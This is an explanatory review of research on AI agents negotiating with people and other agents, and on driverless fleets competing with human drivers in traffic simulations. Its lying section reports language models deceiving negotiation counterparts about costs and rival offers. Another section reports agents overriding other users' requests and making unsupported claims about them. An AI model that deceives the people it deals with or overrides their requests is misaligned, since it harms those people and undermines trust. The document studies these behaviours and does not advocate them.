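Much stronger models have followed GPT-5. They may well find better deals, but whether people who bargain with them end up with more depends on how much of the value the models claim.

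### Do models that lie get more?

A negotiator can get a larger share of the gains by lying about costs, deadlines or rival offers. Zhu and colleagues had 13 models negotiate with one another, then used a language model to find lies in the transcripts and checked its results against human annotators. The rate of lying ranged from about 11% for Grok 4 to 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 34%.

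Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get more of the pie. A difference in lie rate as large as that between a model that always lies and one that never does was associated with an extra 3.2 percentage points. A more typical difference (one standard deviation) was associated with an extra 1.9 points. Both figures are much smaller than GPT-5's lead over the students in the property negotiation, where it took about 10 points more than an even split.

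The link between lying and a larger share may not be causal. A model that lies a lot may also open with tougher offers or concede less often, and those habits could explain the result. Grok 4 lied relatively little and still negotiated competitively. To find out whether lying increases a model's share, researchers would need to compare the same model with and without its lies. Similarly, models that the judge scored higher for reputation got smaller shares, but conceding a lot probably makes a good impression.

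Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate rose from 23% in negotiations with several issues to 50% in price haggling, and o4-mini-high's rose from 6% to 47%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a price negotiation leaves little to argue with except claims that the other side can't check. The students also did worse in price haggling, but the lie analysis covers only negotiations between models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 beat the students by lying.

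### Equal totals from different bargaining styles

People and models can create similar amounts of value while bargaining quite differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours.

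Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the first player sells ten blue chips to the second, they gain $7 between them, however many green chips the buyer pays. At a price of five green chips, the seller gains 50 cents and the buyer gains $6.50. At ten, the seller gains $3 and the buyer gains $4.

In the study, 216 people played in groups of three, and groups of AI agents then played from the same starting positions. In the version with three colours, the human groups achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and the language models a similar 62%. But people tended to propose trades that seemed fair, which others often refused, while GPT-4o proposed trades that left a lot for the other player, who usually accepted.

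A third kind of agent, written specially for the game, did best, with up to 80% of the possible gain. It tracked what each player's chips might be worth to them, based on the trades they had accepted or refused. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, assuming others would accept anything that left them better off. Its proposals were aggressive, and other copies of the agent often refused them.

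People never played against the agents, so we can only guess how a mixed group would divide the gain. Someone trading with GPT-4o might have gained a lot from its concessions. The specially written agent might have taken most of the gain from people, or it might have provoked the kind of resistance that extortionate programs met in the prisoner's dilemma, since it doesn't allow for people who refuse unfair offers. The language models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and a newer model may concede less.

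### Stronger and weaker agents in a real market

People can also send an agent to negotiate for them, and their results then depend partly on whether the other side has a better agent. Anthropic tested this with its own staff in December 2025, in the office market described earlier. Claude first interviewed each participant for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted advertisements and haggled on the company's Slack.

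Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, and they didn't know which run counted until the end.

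| Having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.1 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.2 | 0.378 |

The extra deals probably create new value, because each one moves an item to someone who appears to want it more. The price effects only transfer money between buyer and seller. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and for $38 when Haiku was, so the seller gained $27 at the buyer's expense by having the better agent. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because the company could not randomise which deals took place and Opus may have been better at spotting good opportunities.

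If both sides use the stronger model, the two price effects nearly cancel, and the price is only 23 cents higher than if both had used Haiku. Each person still has a reason to upgrade, whatever the other does. If the stronger model costs more, both may end up paying the company that sells it, only to get roughly the price they started with. In this market, the extra deals would partly compensate them.

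Participants didn't reliably prefer the stronger agent's results even when they could compare the two directly. Before filling in the survey, they saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs, but not which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. The sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus, and someone might sensibly prefer a collection of goods that cost a few dollars more. Still, these participants could see what another agent had achieved with the same belongings, which a real customer can't.

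The market's total of just over $4,000 measures turnover rather than surplus. One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already had, and that purchase counts toward the total like any other. To measure surplus, Anthropic would have needed to know how much each item was worth to its seller and its buyer.

In Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so that the company could check how well the agents understood their tastes. An agent put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as its owner, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners, not because they traded badly.

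People who want an agent to find things they value have to explain their tastes to it, and neither prices nor the number of deals would reflect that effort. Those who explain their tastes poorly may get less out of a market even if every agent in it bargains equally well.

Anthropic also reran the book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model influenced negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. In the earlier market, sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the remaining difference could have been chance. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less. This evidence suggests that a person with a weak agent can't make up for it by telling the agent to bargain aggressively.

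Other researchers have found that instructions matter more. Qian and colleagues describe a study by Imas and colleagues of a market in which people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them. The outcomes varied more than when people negotiated for themselves. Unequal skill at writing instructions could therefore also lead to unequal results, even if everyone had the same model.

### Is the more capable model the better bargainer?

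The office market compared two models from one company. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared nine, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller in a supply chain. The two agree on a quantity q and a total payment T. The seller makes each unit for 30, and the buyer resells it for 60 but can't be certain of the demand D. Their profits are

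buyer: 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T

seller: T − 30 × q,

where E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the buyer can expect to sell. When the two profits are added together, T disappears. The quantity alone determines how much value they create, and the payment alone determines how they divide it. If demand averages 80 units with a standard deviation of 10, the best quantity is 80, which gives a total profit of about 2,160. At a payment of 3,480 each side gets half, and every further unit of payment moves one unit of profit from the buyer to the seller.

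More capable models created more value. When copies of the same model negotiated, the companies' flagship models captured 98.9% of the possible profit, the middle tier 96.4% and the weakest tier 91.0%. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although their instructions told them not to. The middle tier did so in 0.6% and the flagships never did. Both sides would have received zero if they had failed to agree, so a loss-making contract left the agent's owner worse off than no deal. The division rules of bargaining theory never produce that outcome. A company could prevent it with an automatic profit check before its agent signs.

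Capability was a much less reliable predictor of how the surplus was split. In negotiations between copies of the same model, the buyer got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The buyer's average share ranged from 53% to 91% between Qwen versions.

Within one family, the stronger model got more of the surplus. When a GPT-5.2 seller faced the weaker GPT-5-mini instead of another GPT-5.2, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. Switching which of the two models was the seller changed the split by roughly 17 percentage points. This fits the result for Opus and Haiku. The pattern did not hold between families. Google's flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, got 67% of the surplus as a buyer against other companies' flagships and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller, although pairs of Qwen3-Max agents created about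 as much value as pairs of GPT-5.2 agents.

A seller who switched to Qwen3-Max because of its high joint score could therefore lose money. Liang and Xu gave both sides similarly structured instructions, and different instructions might change these tendencies. When the models could send only numerical offers and no messages, the split moved towards the buyer for two of OpenAI's models and towards the seller for two of Google's.

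Patience had the largest influence on the split. The researchers told both agents how much value each side would lose with every round of delay, and these figures explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could account for. More patient sides got larger shares, as bargaining theory predicts. But a company can choose how patiently its agent bargains, so even one that badly needs a contract by Friday can instruct its agent to act as though it had all year. Liang and Xu call this instruction strategic patience, to distinguish it from the value actually lost by waiting, and found that the best setting varied with the role and the model.

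In the experiment, each agent knew how patient the other was, but a company outside the laboratory would first have to convince the other side that it was patient. Instructions may have seemed to matter so little in the office market because telling an agent to be aggressive mainly changes its manner, whereas the supply-chain instructions changed the payoffs that both agents were bargaining over.

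No people took part in the supply-chain negotiations, so the 27% that Qwen3-Max kept is weak evidence of what it would get from a human buyer. But people who rely on one of these agents get whatever it negotiates, and the figures suggest that their choice of vendor can matter as much to them as choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one.

### When everyone sends an agent

People in a group may all end up with less if each has their own agent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four everyday settings in which several users share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. They tested frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba with simulated users. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

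When larger teams of agents stalled, the failure only wasted value. Agents sometimes overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted, and these failures could also move value from one user to another. A user whose agent does this may get a better lunch while the group's result gets worse.

A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. Requiring agents to read their messages before ordering helped with food orders. Using a single agent for everyone avoids conflicts between agents, but that agent must decide whose wishes come first, and a group score would not show whether it consistently favoured the same person.

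### The cost of looking like an AI

The students who lost ground to GPT-5 faced a capable opponent, but a player can also get less because people believe it is an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) measured this effect with 2,234 people and no AI players.

Participants played in groups of three and divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a division, which might leave the third with little or nothing, or all three could agree. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but a human made every decision. Players didn't know their own labels, so those labelled AI had no reason to bargain differently at the start. One randomly chosen round determined each person's bonus.

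| In groups with both labels | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |

People labelled as AI earned about 18% less. The joint score in this game can't show that penalty, because every deal splits 12 points regardless of the labels.

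The gap was visible from the first offer of a round. Among players who faced one opponent labeled "human" and one labeled "AI", those who appeared to the others as human offered an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Those who appeared as AI made nearly the same distinction, offering 3.2 and 2.6. The gap in earnings showed no clear sign of shrinking over the ten rounds, although the groups stayed together and everyone had time to see how the others behaved.

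Being left out of deals accounted for 29% of the gap, and worse terms within deals for the other 71%. Even when all three players accepted the division, those labelled AI earned about 12 pence less per round. Godazgar and colleagues conclude that a safeguard that only tracks who takes part in decisions can miss unequal terms. Their analysis of three-player deals is weaker evidence than the overall gap, because they had not planned it in advance and it covers only the deals that groups reached.

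It is unclear why people offered less to an AI. They may have expected it to accept a smaller share and tried to exploit that, or they may have thought it deserved less. If players had successfully exploited AI partners, they should have kept more in two-player deals with them than with humans. They kept 5.37 points with an AI partner and 5.26 with a human one, a difference that could be due to chance.

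The researchers told some groups that the AI players were acting on behalf of a human, but this hardly narrowed the gap. It was £0.148 per round in those groups and £0.160 in groups told that the AI acted for itself, though the data can't rule out a modest effect. In the experiment by von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, by contrast, people shared money with a machine considerably more often when they knew that a human would collect it. Those participants were deciding whether to be generous, while people in the bargaining game were competing for the same 12 points, which may have made them less sympathetic to someone they couldn't see.

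Every player was human, so Godazgar and colleagues measured reactions to the label, not the value of having an AI bargain for you. An actual agent might earn enough extra to cover the penalty. If people gave it 18% less, it would need to be about 21% better at bargaining than its owner for the owner to break even. GPT-5 took 60% of the pie from trained students in the property negotiation, so some agents may easily exceed that threshold in some settings. The penalty also applies only when a person on the other side knows or suspects that the opponent is an AI, so it wouldn't arise in markets where agents deal only with each other.

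The label gives owners a reason to hide that their agent is an AI. A rule that agents must identify themselves would protect the people they bargain with from being misled, but it might reduce the owner's gain. Disclosure can also help the agent, as it did for the extortionate program in the long games run by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. People in those games had no other partner, whereas in the three-player game they could make a deal with somebody else. The people who need an agent most, such as those who struggle with the language of the negotiation, would find it hardest to avoid the penalty for disclosure by bargaining in person.

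## Driverless fleets and human drivers choosing routes

Human drivers compete with a driverless fleet for room on the road, though they don't negotiate with it. If the fleet fills the quicker street, anyone left on the slower one loses time. So far, researchers have studied this almost entirely in simulations of mixed traffic, meaning roads that human drivers share with driverless vehicles.

### Route choice as a congestion game

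In a congestion game, players choose among shared resources, and each resource gets worse as more players use it. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, study a small example in which 1,000 drivers cross a city every morning by one of two routes. ("CAV" stands for connected and autonomous vehicle.) Route A is short but narrow, and route B is longer but has more room. With q cars on a route, the trip in minutes takes

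A: 5 × (1 + (q/500)²)

B: 15 × (1 + (q/800)²).

If drivers care only about time, they keep switching until neither route is quicker. The result is a user equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by changing route while the others stay on theirs. Here, 755 cars use A and 245 use B, and every trip takes 16.4 minutes.

The system optimum is the division of traffic with the lowest total travel time. It puts only 597 cars on A, where the trip takes 12.1 minutes, and 403 on B, where it takes 18.8. The average trip takes 14.8 minutes.

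The user equilibrium differs from the system optimum because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. At the user equilibrium, one more car on A adds about 23 minutes to everyone else's trips combined, while one more on B adds about 3. A driver who moved from A to B would save the others about 20 minutes in total but gain nothing. Yi and Wei (2026) explain in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* that a toll equal to the delay each driver causes would lead selfish drivers to the system optimum. That outcome is no longer guaranteed if only some of the cars take the delay into account.

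Moving from the user equilibrium to the optimum cuts the average trip by about a tenth, but the 403 people on B, the slow road, take 2.4 minutes longer than before. The optimum requires some people to take B, and the average is the same whoever they are.

### How drivers choose and learn

Real drivers also care about things other than time, such as scenery or a dislike of tunnels. Transport researchers usually model this with the logit formula, which gives the proportion of drivers who choose A:

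P_A = exp(−T_A/β) / [exp(−T_A/β) + exp(−T_B/β)].

T_A and T_B are the travel times drivers expect, and β measures how widely their other preferences vary. If A is 5 minutes quicker, 99% of drivers choose it when β is 1, but only 73% when β is 5.

In the simulation, each driver has fixed tastes and learns from experience. After each trip, the driver's new estimate for that route is 80% of the old estimate plus 20% of the latest travel time. Someone who expected 14 minutes and took 19 now expects 15. The estimate for the other route doesn't change, so a driver may keep avoiding a road long after it has cleared. Drivers also pick a route at random one day in ten, which gives them a chance to discover that a road has cleared.

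Jamróz and colleagues set β at 5. The logit formula alone, without the random trips, would then put about 670 drivers on A, taking 14.0 minutes, and 330 on B, taking 17.5. The average of 15.2 minutes is shorter than at the user equilibrium, because drivers who prefer B for reasons other than time leave more room on A. But A is still quicker than B, and a fleet that cares only about time can take advantage of the difference.

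### A selfish fleet, small and large

After 200 simulated days, the researchers replaced some of the human drivers with a centrally controlled fleet. Each morning, the fleet's operator divided its cars between the two routes, knowing exactly how many human drivers would take each. The cars had no other advantage. Once traffic had settled again, the researchers compared travel times with those before the change.

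A small fleet that minimised its own total travel time sent all its cars down route A. The fleet gained, and the human drivers lost. The table below shows why, using the logit formula and the two travel-time equations. The calculation leaves out random trips and gradual learning, so its figures differ somewhat from the simulation's.

| Fleet's share of traffic | Fleet's average trip | Human drivers' average trip | Everyone's average trip |
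|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.2 min | 15.2 min |
| 10% | 14.3 min | 15.4 min | 15.3 min |
| 50% | 15.3 min | 14.7 min | 15.0 min |
| 80% | 15.0 min | 14.1 min | 14.9 min |

With 10% of the traffic, the fleet saves its passengers nearly a minute and adds about a quarter of a minute to each human driver's trip. This counts as exploitation because the operator is acting on a prediction of what the drivers will do. The joint score also gets slightly worse.

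The effect on human drivers reverses when the fleet is large, because its cars then mostly delay each other. The operator therefore moves some of them to route B, and human drivers take up the space on route A. Jamróz and colleagues found that this reversal happens at a fleet share of around 25%, compared with 28% in the simplified calculation. With 80% of the traffic, the selfish fleet saves human drivers about a minute but saves its own passengers almost no time.

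At 50%, the fleet is a little slower than the drivers it replaced. This may explain why Jamróz and colleagues say in one passage that large selfish fleets hurt themselves and in another that they are quicker than the drivers they replaced. The operator responds to human choices each morning instead of committing to a plan as a leader would, so it can't stop people from filling the road space it leaves.

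Travel times also become more unequal. In the calculation, the difference in travel time between the two routes grows from 3.6 minutes without a fleet to 5.7 minutes when the fleet makes up 80% of the traffic. The researchers measure inequality with the "equity gap", the standard deviation of all travel times on a given day. This daily measure may overstate the unfairness to regular passengers, because the operator assigns its cars to routes at random each day, so a passenger who gets the slow route one day may get the fast one the next.

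### What makes drivers easier to exploit

The more human choices depend on things other than time, the more a small fleet can gain. If β rises from 5 to 10, the logit formula makes A 5.3 minutes quicker than B instead of 3.6, so fleet cars can save more time by taking A. If drivers care only about time, both routes take equally long and the fleet has nothing to gain. If 100 fleet cars then move to A, human drivers switch to B until the trips are equal again, and everyone still takes 16.4 minutes. Jamróz and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where noisier choices helped small selfish fleets and usually left human drivers slightly worse off. Human drivers gained the most when their choices were less noisy, especially from large fleets.

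Drivers who are hard to exploit aren't necessarily better off. The exploited drivers in the table take 15.4 minutes, a minute less than drivers who care only about time and whom no small fleet can exploit. Comparing against the pre-AI baseline shows how much the exploited drivers lost to the fleet, but not how well the roads worked before it arrived.

Light traffic also makes drivers easier to exploit. Under the logit formula, with 250 cars instead of 1,000, route A is about 9 minutes quicker than B, yet roughly one driver in seven still takes B. With 2,600 cars, a trip takes around 46 minutes on either route, and the difference is only 1 minute. On crowded roads, even a small imbalance in traffic adds several minutes to a trip, which soon outweighs any preference for one route's scenery. In the simulation, fleets gained considerably in light traffic while human drivers lost, but in very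 heavy traffic the two groups fared about the same. The researchers contradict themselves about intermediate congestion, reporting in the text that the fleet does better than human drivers and in a figure caption that it does worse.

### When a fleet wants more customers

A fleet's operator could have goals other than saving the fleet time. Jamróz and colleagues describe five. For each, the operator minimises a weighted sum of the fleet's total travel time and the human drivers' total, and the weights define the goal.

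| Goal | Weight on the fleet's time | Weight on human drivers' time |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 |
| Social | 1 | 1 |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 |
| Disruptive | 1 | −9 |

A small social fleet sent all its cars down route B, the opposite of what a selfish fleet did, and this left its passengers worse off. When a social fleet made up a very large share of traffic, both its passengers and human drivers gained. An altruistic fleet helped human drivers, but its own passengers fared much worse as it grew. Small malicious and disruptive fleets behaved much like selfish ones, but large ones made traffic swing back and forth between the routes and lengthened everyone's trips, including those of their own passengers.

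A company may want to slow other drivers down, even to its own detriment, because doing so can win it customers. In a further experiment, not included in their 2024 preprint *Social impact of CAVs*, Jamróz and colleagues let people join or leave the fleet. People compared the expected travel times, with some allowance for the convenience of not driving. Malicious and disruptive fleets won the largest market shares across a range of settings. In bargaining terms, they gained customers by worsening the disagreement point, which here is driving yourself.

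*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) shows that a fleet can achieve something similar without setting out to harm anyone. The fleet's operator only wants as many customers as possible, and people differ in how much they like automated driving. In an invented example, 100 people travel on two identical roads. A road takes 10 minutes with 20 cars on it, 18 minutes with 50 and 30 minutes with 80. For 80 of the people, who like being driven, a minute in a driverless car feels like 0.6 minutes at the wheel. For the other 20, who dislike it, a minute feels like 1.2 minutes.

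| | Even split every day | 80 cars on one road and 20 on the other, chosen by coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 18 min | 20 min on average |
| Fleet trip for the 80 enthusiasts | 18 min (feels like 10.8) | 30 min (feels like 18) |
| Fleet trip for the 20 sceptics | 18 min (feels like 21.6) | 10 min (feels like 12) |
| Who joins the fleet | The enthusiasts | Everyone |
| Average trip | 18 min | 26 min |

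The coin toss prevents independent drivers from knowing which road will be quiet and taking it. The operator knows and reserves that road for the customers who are hardest to persuade, while its most enthusiastic customers get the slowest trips. Everyone prefers the fleet to driving alone, even though the average trip is 8 minutes longer than before.

Random routing of this kind also forces independent drivers to leave much earlier to be reasonably sure of arriving on time, even if their average travel time stays the same. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) extends the approach to several fleets that compete by offering travel times to drivers.

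An individual driver is unlikely to notice a fleet's coordination, since a road filled by a fleet looks like any other busy road. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) develops a theory for detecting coordinated fleets from traffic flows. A regulator would need something like it to tell a selfish fleet from a malicious one.

### Six goals for cars that learn separately

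One operator controls the driverless cars in these models. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) instead simulated cars that learn individually. The simulation had 1,200 drivers on the road network of Csömör, a small Hungarian town, with three possible routes for each trip. After 1,000 simulated days, driverless cars that learned by trial and error replaced 377 of the drivers. The human drivers' estimates stayed fixed for the next 3,000 days, and then both groups learned for another 2,000.

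The researchers tried six rewards built from four travel times: the car's own, the average for driverless cars, the average for human drivers and the average for everyone. The reward they call altruistic is closer to the social goal above because it covers everyone's travel time. In the table, a positive number means shorter trips than before the driverless cars arrived.

| Reward | What each car tries to do | Driverless cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
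|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Shorten its own trip | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| Collaborative | Shorten its own and other driverless cars' trips | +4.28% | −0.71% | +0.86% |
| Competitive | Shorten its own trip and lengthen human drivers' | +4.59% | −0.75% | +0.93% |
| Social | Shorten its own trip and everyone's | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
| Altruistic | Shorten everyone's trips | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
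| Malicious | Lengthen human drivers' trips | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

The first four rewards all counted a car's own travel time, and they produced almost the same result. Driverless cars gained over 4% and human drivers lost about 0.7%, while the overall average improved. The social reward barely reduced human drivers' losses, even though half its weight was on everyone's travel time.

The altruistic cars failed at their goal, since traffic as a whole got 7% slower. Akman and colleagues take this as a sign that the goal is hard to learn. A likely reason is that one car's choice barely changes an average over all the vehicles that set off within five minutes of it, so the car learns almost nothing about whether it chose well. The same problem may explain why the social reward had so little effect, since the car could easily influence only the part based on its own travel time.

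The effects also varied across the town, with human drivers losing time on some trips and noticing no difference or saving time on others. Between one pair of start and end points that the researchers examined closely, the self-serving cars filled the best routes and a few more human drivers ended up on the worst one.

### Charging each car for the delay it causes

Psarou and colleagues tackled the learning problem in their Ingolstadt simulation by measuring the delay that each car causes. After each simulated day, they ran the day again without one of the driverless cars, keeping every other vehicle's route and departure time the same. The difference in the others' travel times is that car's marginal cost. For car i, it is

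mᵢ = Σ (eⱼ with car i − eⱼ without car i),

where eⱼ is the travel time of vehicle j and the sum runs over every vehicle except i. The car's reward is

rᵢ = −eᵢ − β × mᵢ.

This β is the weight on the delay a car causes others and is unrelated to the β in the logit formula. When β is 0, the car is selfish. If a car's trip takes 10 minutes and it delays other vehicles by 4 minutes in total, a β of 0.1 gives it a reward of −10.4.

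The group had already tried a version of this reward in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025). In that study's small test network, the user equilibrium was also the system optimum, so the cars had no conflict of interest and only had to learn which routes to take. With one learning method, the marginal-cost reward cut the driverless cars' average trip from 62.0 to 57.7 seconds and the human drivers' from 64.4 to 51.1 seconds.

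Ingolstadt is a harder test because a driverless car there can gain at other people's expense. Human drivers chose among four routes for 300 days, and then driverless cars replaced 40% of the drivers. The driverless cars trained for 10,000 days, and the researchers measured travel times over another 100. The table shows changes from the period before the driverless cars arrived, and positive numbers again mean shorter trips.

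| Which driverless cars count costs to others (β = 0.1) | Human drivers | Driverless cars | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all selfish) | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| All | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |
| The most influential 10% | −1.50% | +3.78% | +0.61% |
| A random 10% | −1.60% | +3.75% | +0.54% |

The overall average in the selfish case is just the two groups' results weighted by their size:

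0.6 × (−1.66) + 0.4 × 3.74 = +0.50.

The overall result improves even though 60% of the vehicles lose, because the other 40% gain more than twice as much per vehicle as the 60% lose. Applying the same weights to the next row reproduces its +0.88%.

When the driverless cars put a small weight on harm to others, the loss to human drivers fell by about a third, though human drivers were still worse off than before the driverless cars arrived. Psarou and colleagues say the driverless cars also became better off, but the change from 3.74% to 3.79% is far smaller than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so it is safer to say that the driverless cars lost nothing noticeable.

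Larger weights worked less well. Doubling β to 0.2 gained human drivers only another 0.1 points, while driverless cars lost 1.3 points and all traffic lost 0.5. The average was then slightly worse than with selfish cars. At 0.5, both the driverless cars and traffic as a whole did worse still. This is surprising, because a weight of 1 would count a minute of someone else's time the same as a minute of the car's own. Noise in the measured delays may explain it. Removing one car can shift many others by a few seconds at junctions, and a large weight would amplify those chance shifts along with the useful information.

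The method also needs a lot of computing, because each driverless car requires an extra simulation for every day of training, which adds up to more than 4 million. Psarou and colleagues therefore tried applying the new reward only to the cars whose route choices had the largest effect on total travel time. When they chose the top 40% of cars, human drivers kept about two thirds of the improvement, with about 40% fewer extra simulations.

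When only the 10% of driverless cars with the most influence on traffic took into account the delays they caused others, those cars ended up 0.18% slower than before, while the remaining driverless cars were 4.21% faster. About 41 cars had lost the benefit of being driverless, and a passenger who found out would have good reason to switch to a selfish car. However, accounting for others' delays may not be the only cause of the difference. The comparison is with other driverless cars, not with the same 41 under selfish routing, and cars with a large influence on traffic may have had less to gain in the first place. When a random 10% accounted for others' delays instead, they still gained 3.45%.

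On a 20-minute trip, human drivers lose only 20 seconds under selfish routing, and driverless cars save 45 seconds. With the new reward, human drivers get back about 7 seconds. These figures are averages of three runs, but human drivers also lost time in a second simulation, set in the French town of Provins.

None of these studies used real drivers. The simulated human drivers in Ingolstadt had stopped learning, so they couldn't adapt. Those in Akman and colleagues' study could, and they still lost about 0.7%, which suggests that adapting reduces the harm without removing it. The two studies used different towns and learning methods, so comparing their results doesn't show how much adapting helps.

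Jamróz and colleagues argue that real cities would be easier to exploit than their model, because they have more routes and less consistent drivers. But they concede that navigation apps may make drivers better informed, and that no real operator could predict human choices perfectly. The three research teams overlap heavily and work at the same university in Kraków, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

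### When a city steers the fleet

A public planner could use driverless cars to reduce congestion for everyone. In *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) trained a program to route driverless cars so as to minimise the total time all vehicles spend in the network. Simulated human drivers, meanwhile, gradually shifted towards quicker roads. The program prevented long queues and could restore the flow of traffic after accidents.

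In this arrangement, the passengers in the driverless cars take any slower routes. Lazar and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, all routes used by selfish drivers take the same time, and every other route takes at least as long. Human drivers would switch to any quicker route, so the planner's cars can never be faster on average than theirs.

The two-route city shows how large the sacrifice can be. Suppose human drivers care only about time, so every trip takes 16.4 minutes. A planner with 200 cars achieves nothing by sending them all down B, because 200 human drivers switch from B to A and the totals stay the same. If the planner sends 403 cars down B, no human drivers are left there to switch, and the city reaches the system optimum.

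| | Before | Planner sends 403 cars down B |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 16.4 min | 12.1 min |
| Driverless-car passengers | 16.4 min | 18.8 min |
| Everyone | 16.4 min | 14.8 min |

This is the reverse of what a small selfish fleet does. The passengers lose 2.4 minutes each, and human drivers gain 4.3 minutes without doing anything. Taking turns on A wouldn't solve the problem, because the optimum requires every driverless car to be on B. *Optimal routing for autonomous vehicles* notes that users may see such routing as unfair and proposes a method that gives them more equitable routes.

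The city could also compensate the passengers. Human drivers save about 2,550 minutes in total and passengers lose about 965, so a toll on A could pay for cheaper fares and still leave both groups better off. Lazar and colleagues expect a city to use such incentives to get the fleet owner to cooperate. Without compensation, passengers would have a reason to leave the planner's fleet, and altruistic fleets attracted the fewest customers in Jamróz and colleagues' switching experiment.

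Driverless cars designed to reduce total travel time can also increase it. Yi and Wei studied "altruistic" cars, which each choose the route that adds the least to everyone's total travel time. On separate parallel routes like A and B, these cars never increase the total, and they make no difference if all the routes take equally long when empty. But on some networks with connecting roads, a small number of altruistic cars increases the total. In one example, it rose as their share of traffic grew from zero to about 5%, because they took a slower road to relieve the others and lost more time than everyone else saved.

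## Who gives way on the road

Drivers also compete for space at much closer range, when they merge, meet at a junction or encounter a pedestrian. Whoever goes first usually gains a few seconds. The other waits, and may also have to brake hard or accept a slightly higher risk of a crash. Average travel times don't measure the hard braking or the added risk.

### Planning around a driver's reaction

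Most early planning methods for driverless cars predicted what other drivers would do and then kept out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had the car choose its actions according to how a nearby driver would react to them. The car then plans as a Stackelberg leader. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, sets out the method in two steps:

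u_H*(x, u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)).

x is the current position and speed of both cars, u_R is the driverless car's planned steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and u_H is the human's. R_R is the driverless car's reward and R_H is the human's. The first line gives the human's best response to any plan the driverless car might choose. The second line gives the plan that is best for the driverless car, given the human's predicted response. The driverless car carries out only the first step of this plan, then works out a new one.

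The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to learn the human's reward from people's driving in a simulator. This method infers a reward that would explain what someone does.

To improve a plan, the car also needs to know how the human's response would shift if the plan changed slightly. That is

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a driver behind the car would like to travel at 30 metres per second but also wants to match the car's speed. The driver's reward is −(v − 30)² − (v − c)², where v is the driver's speed and c is the car's. The driver's best response is halfway between 30 and c, or v = (30 + c)/2. The formula gives the same slope, −(1/−4) × 2 = 0.5, so the driver slows by half a metre per second for every metre per second that the car slows. The car would have to slow to 20 to bring the driver down to 25.

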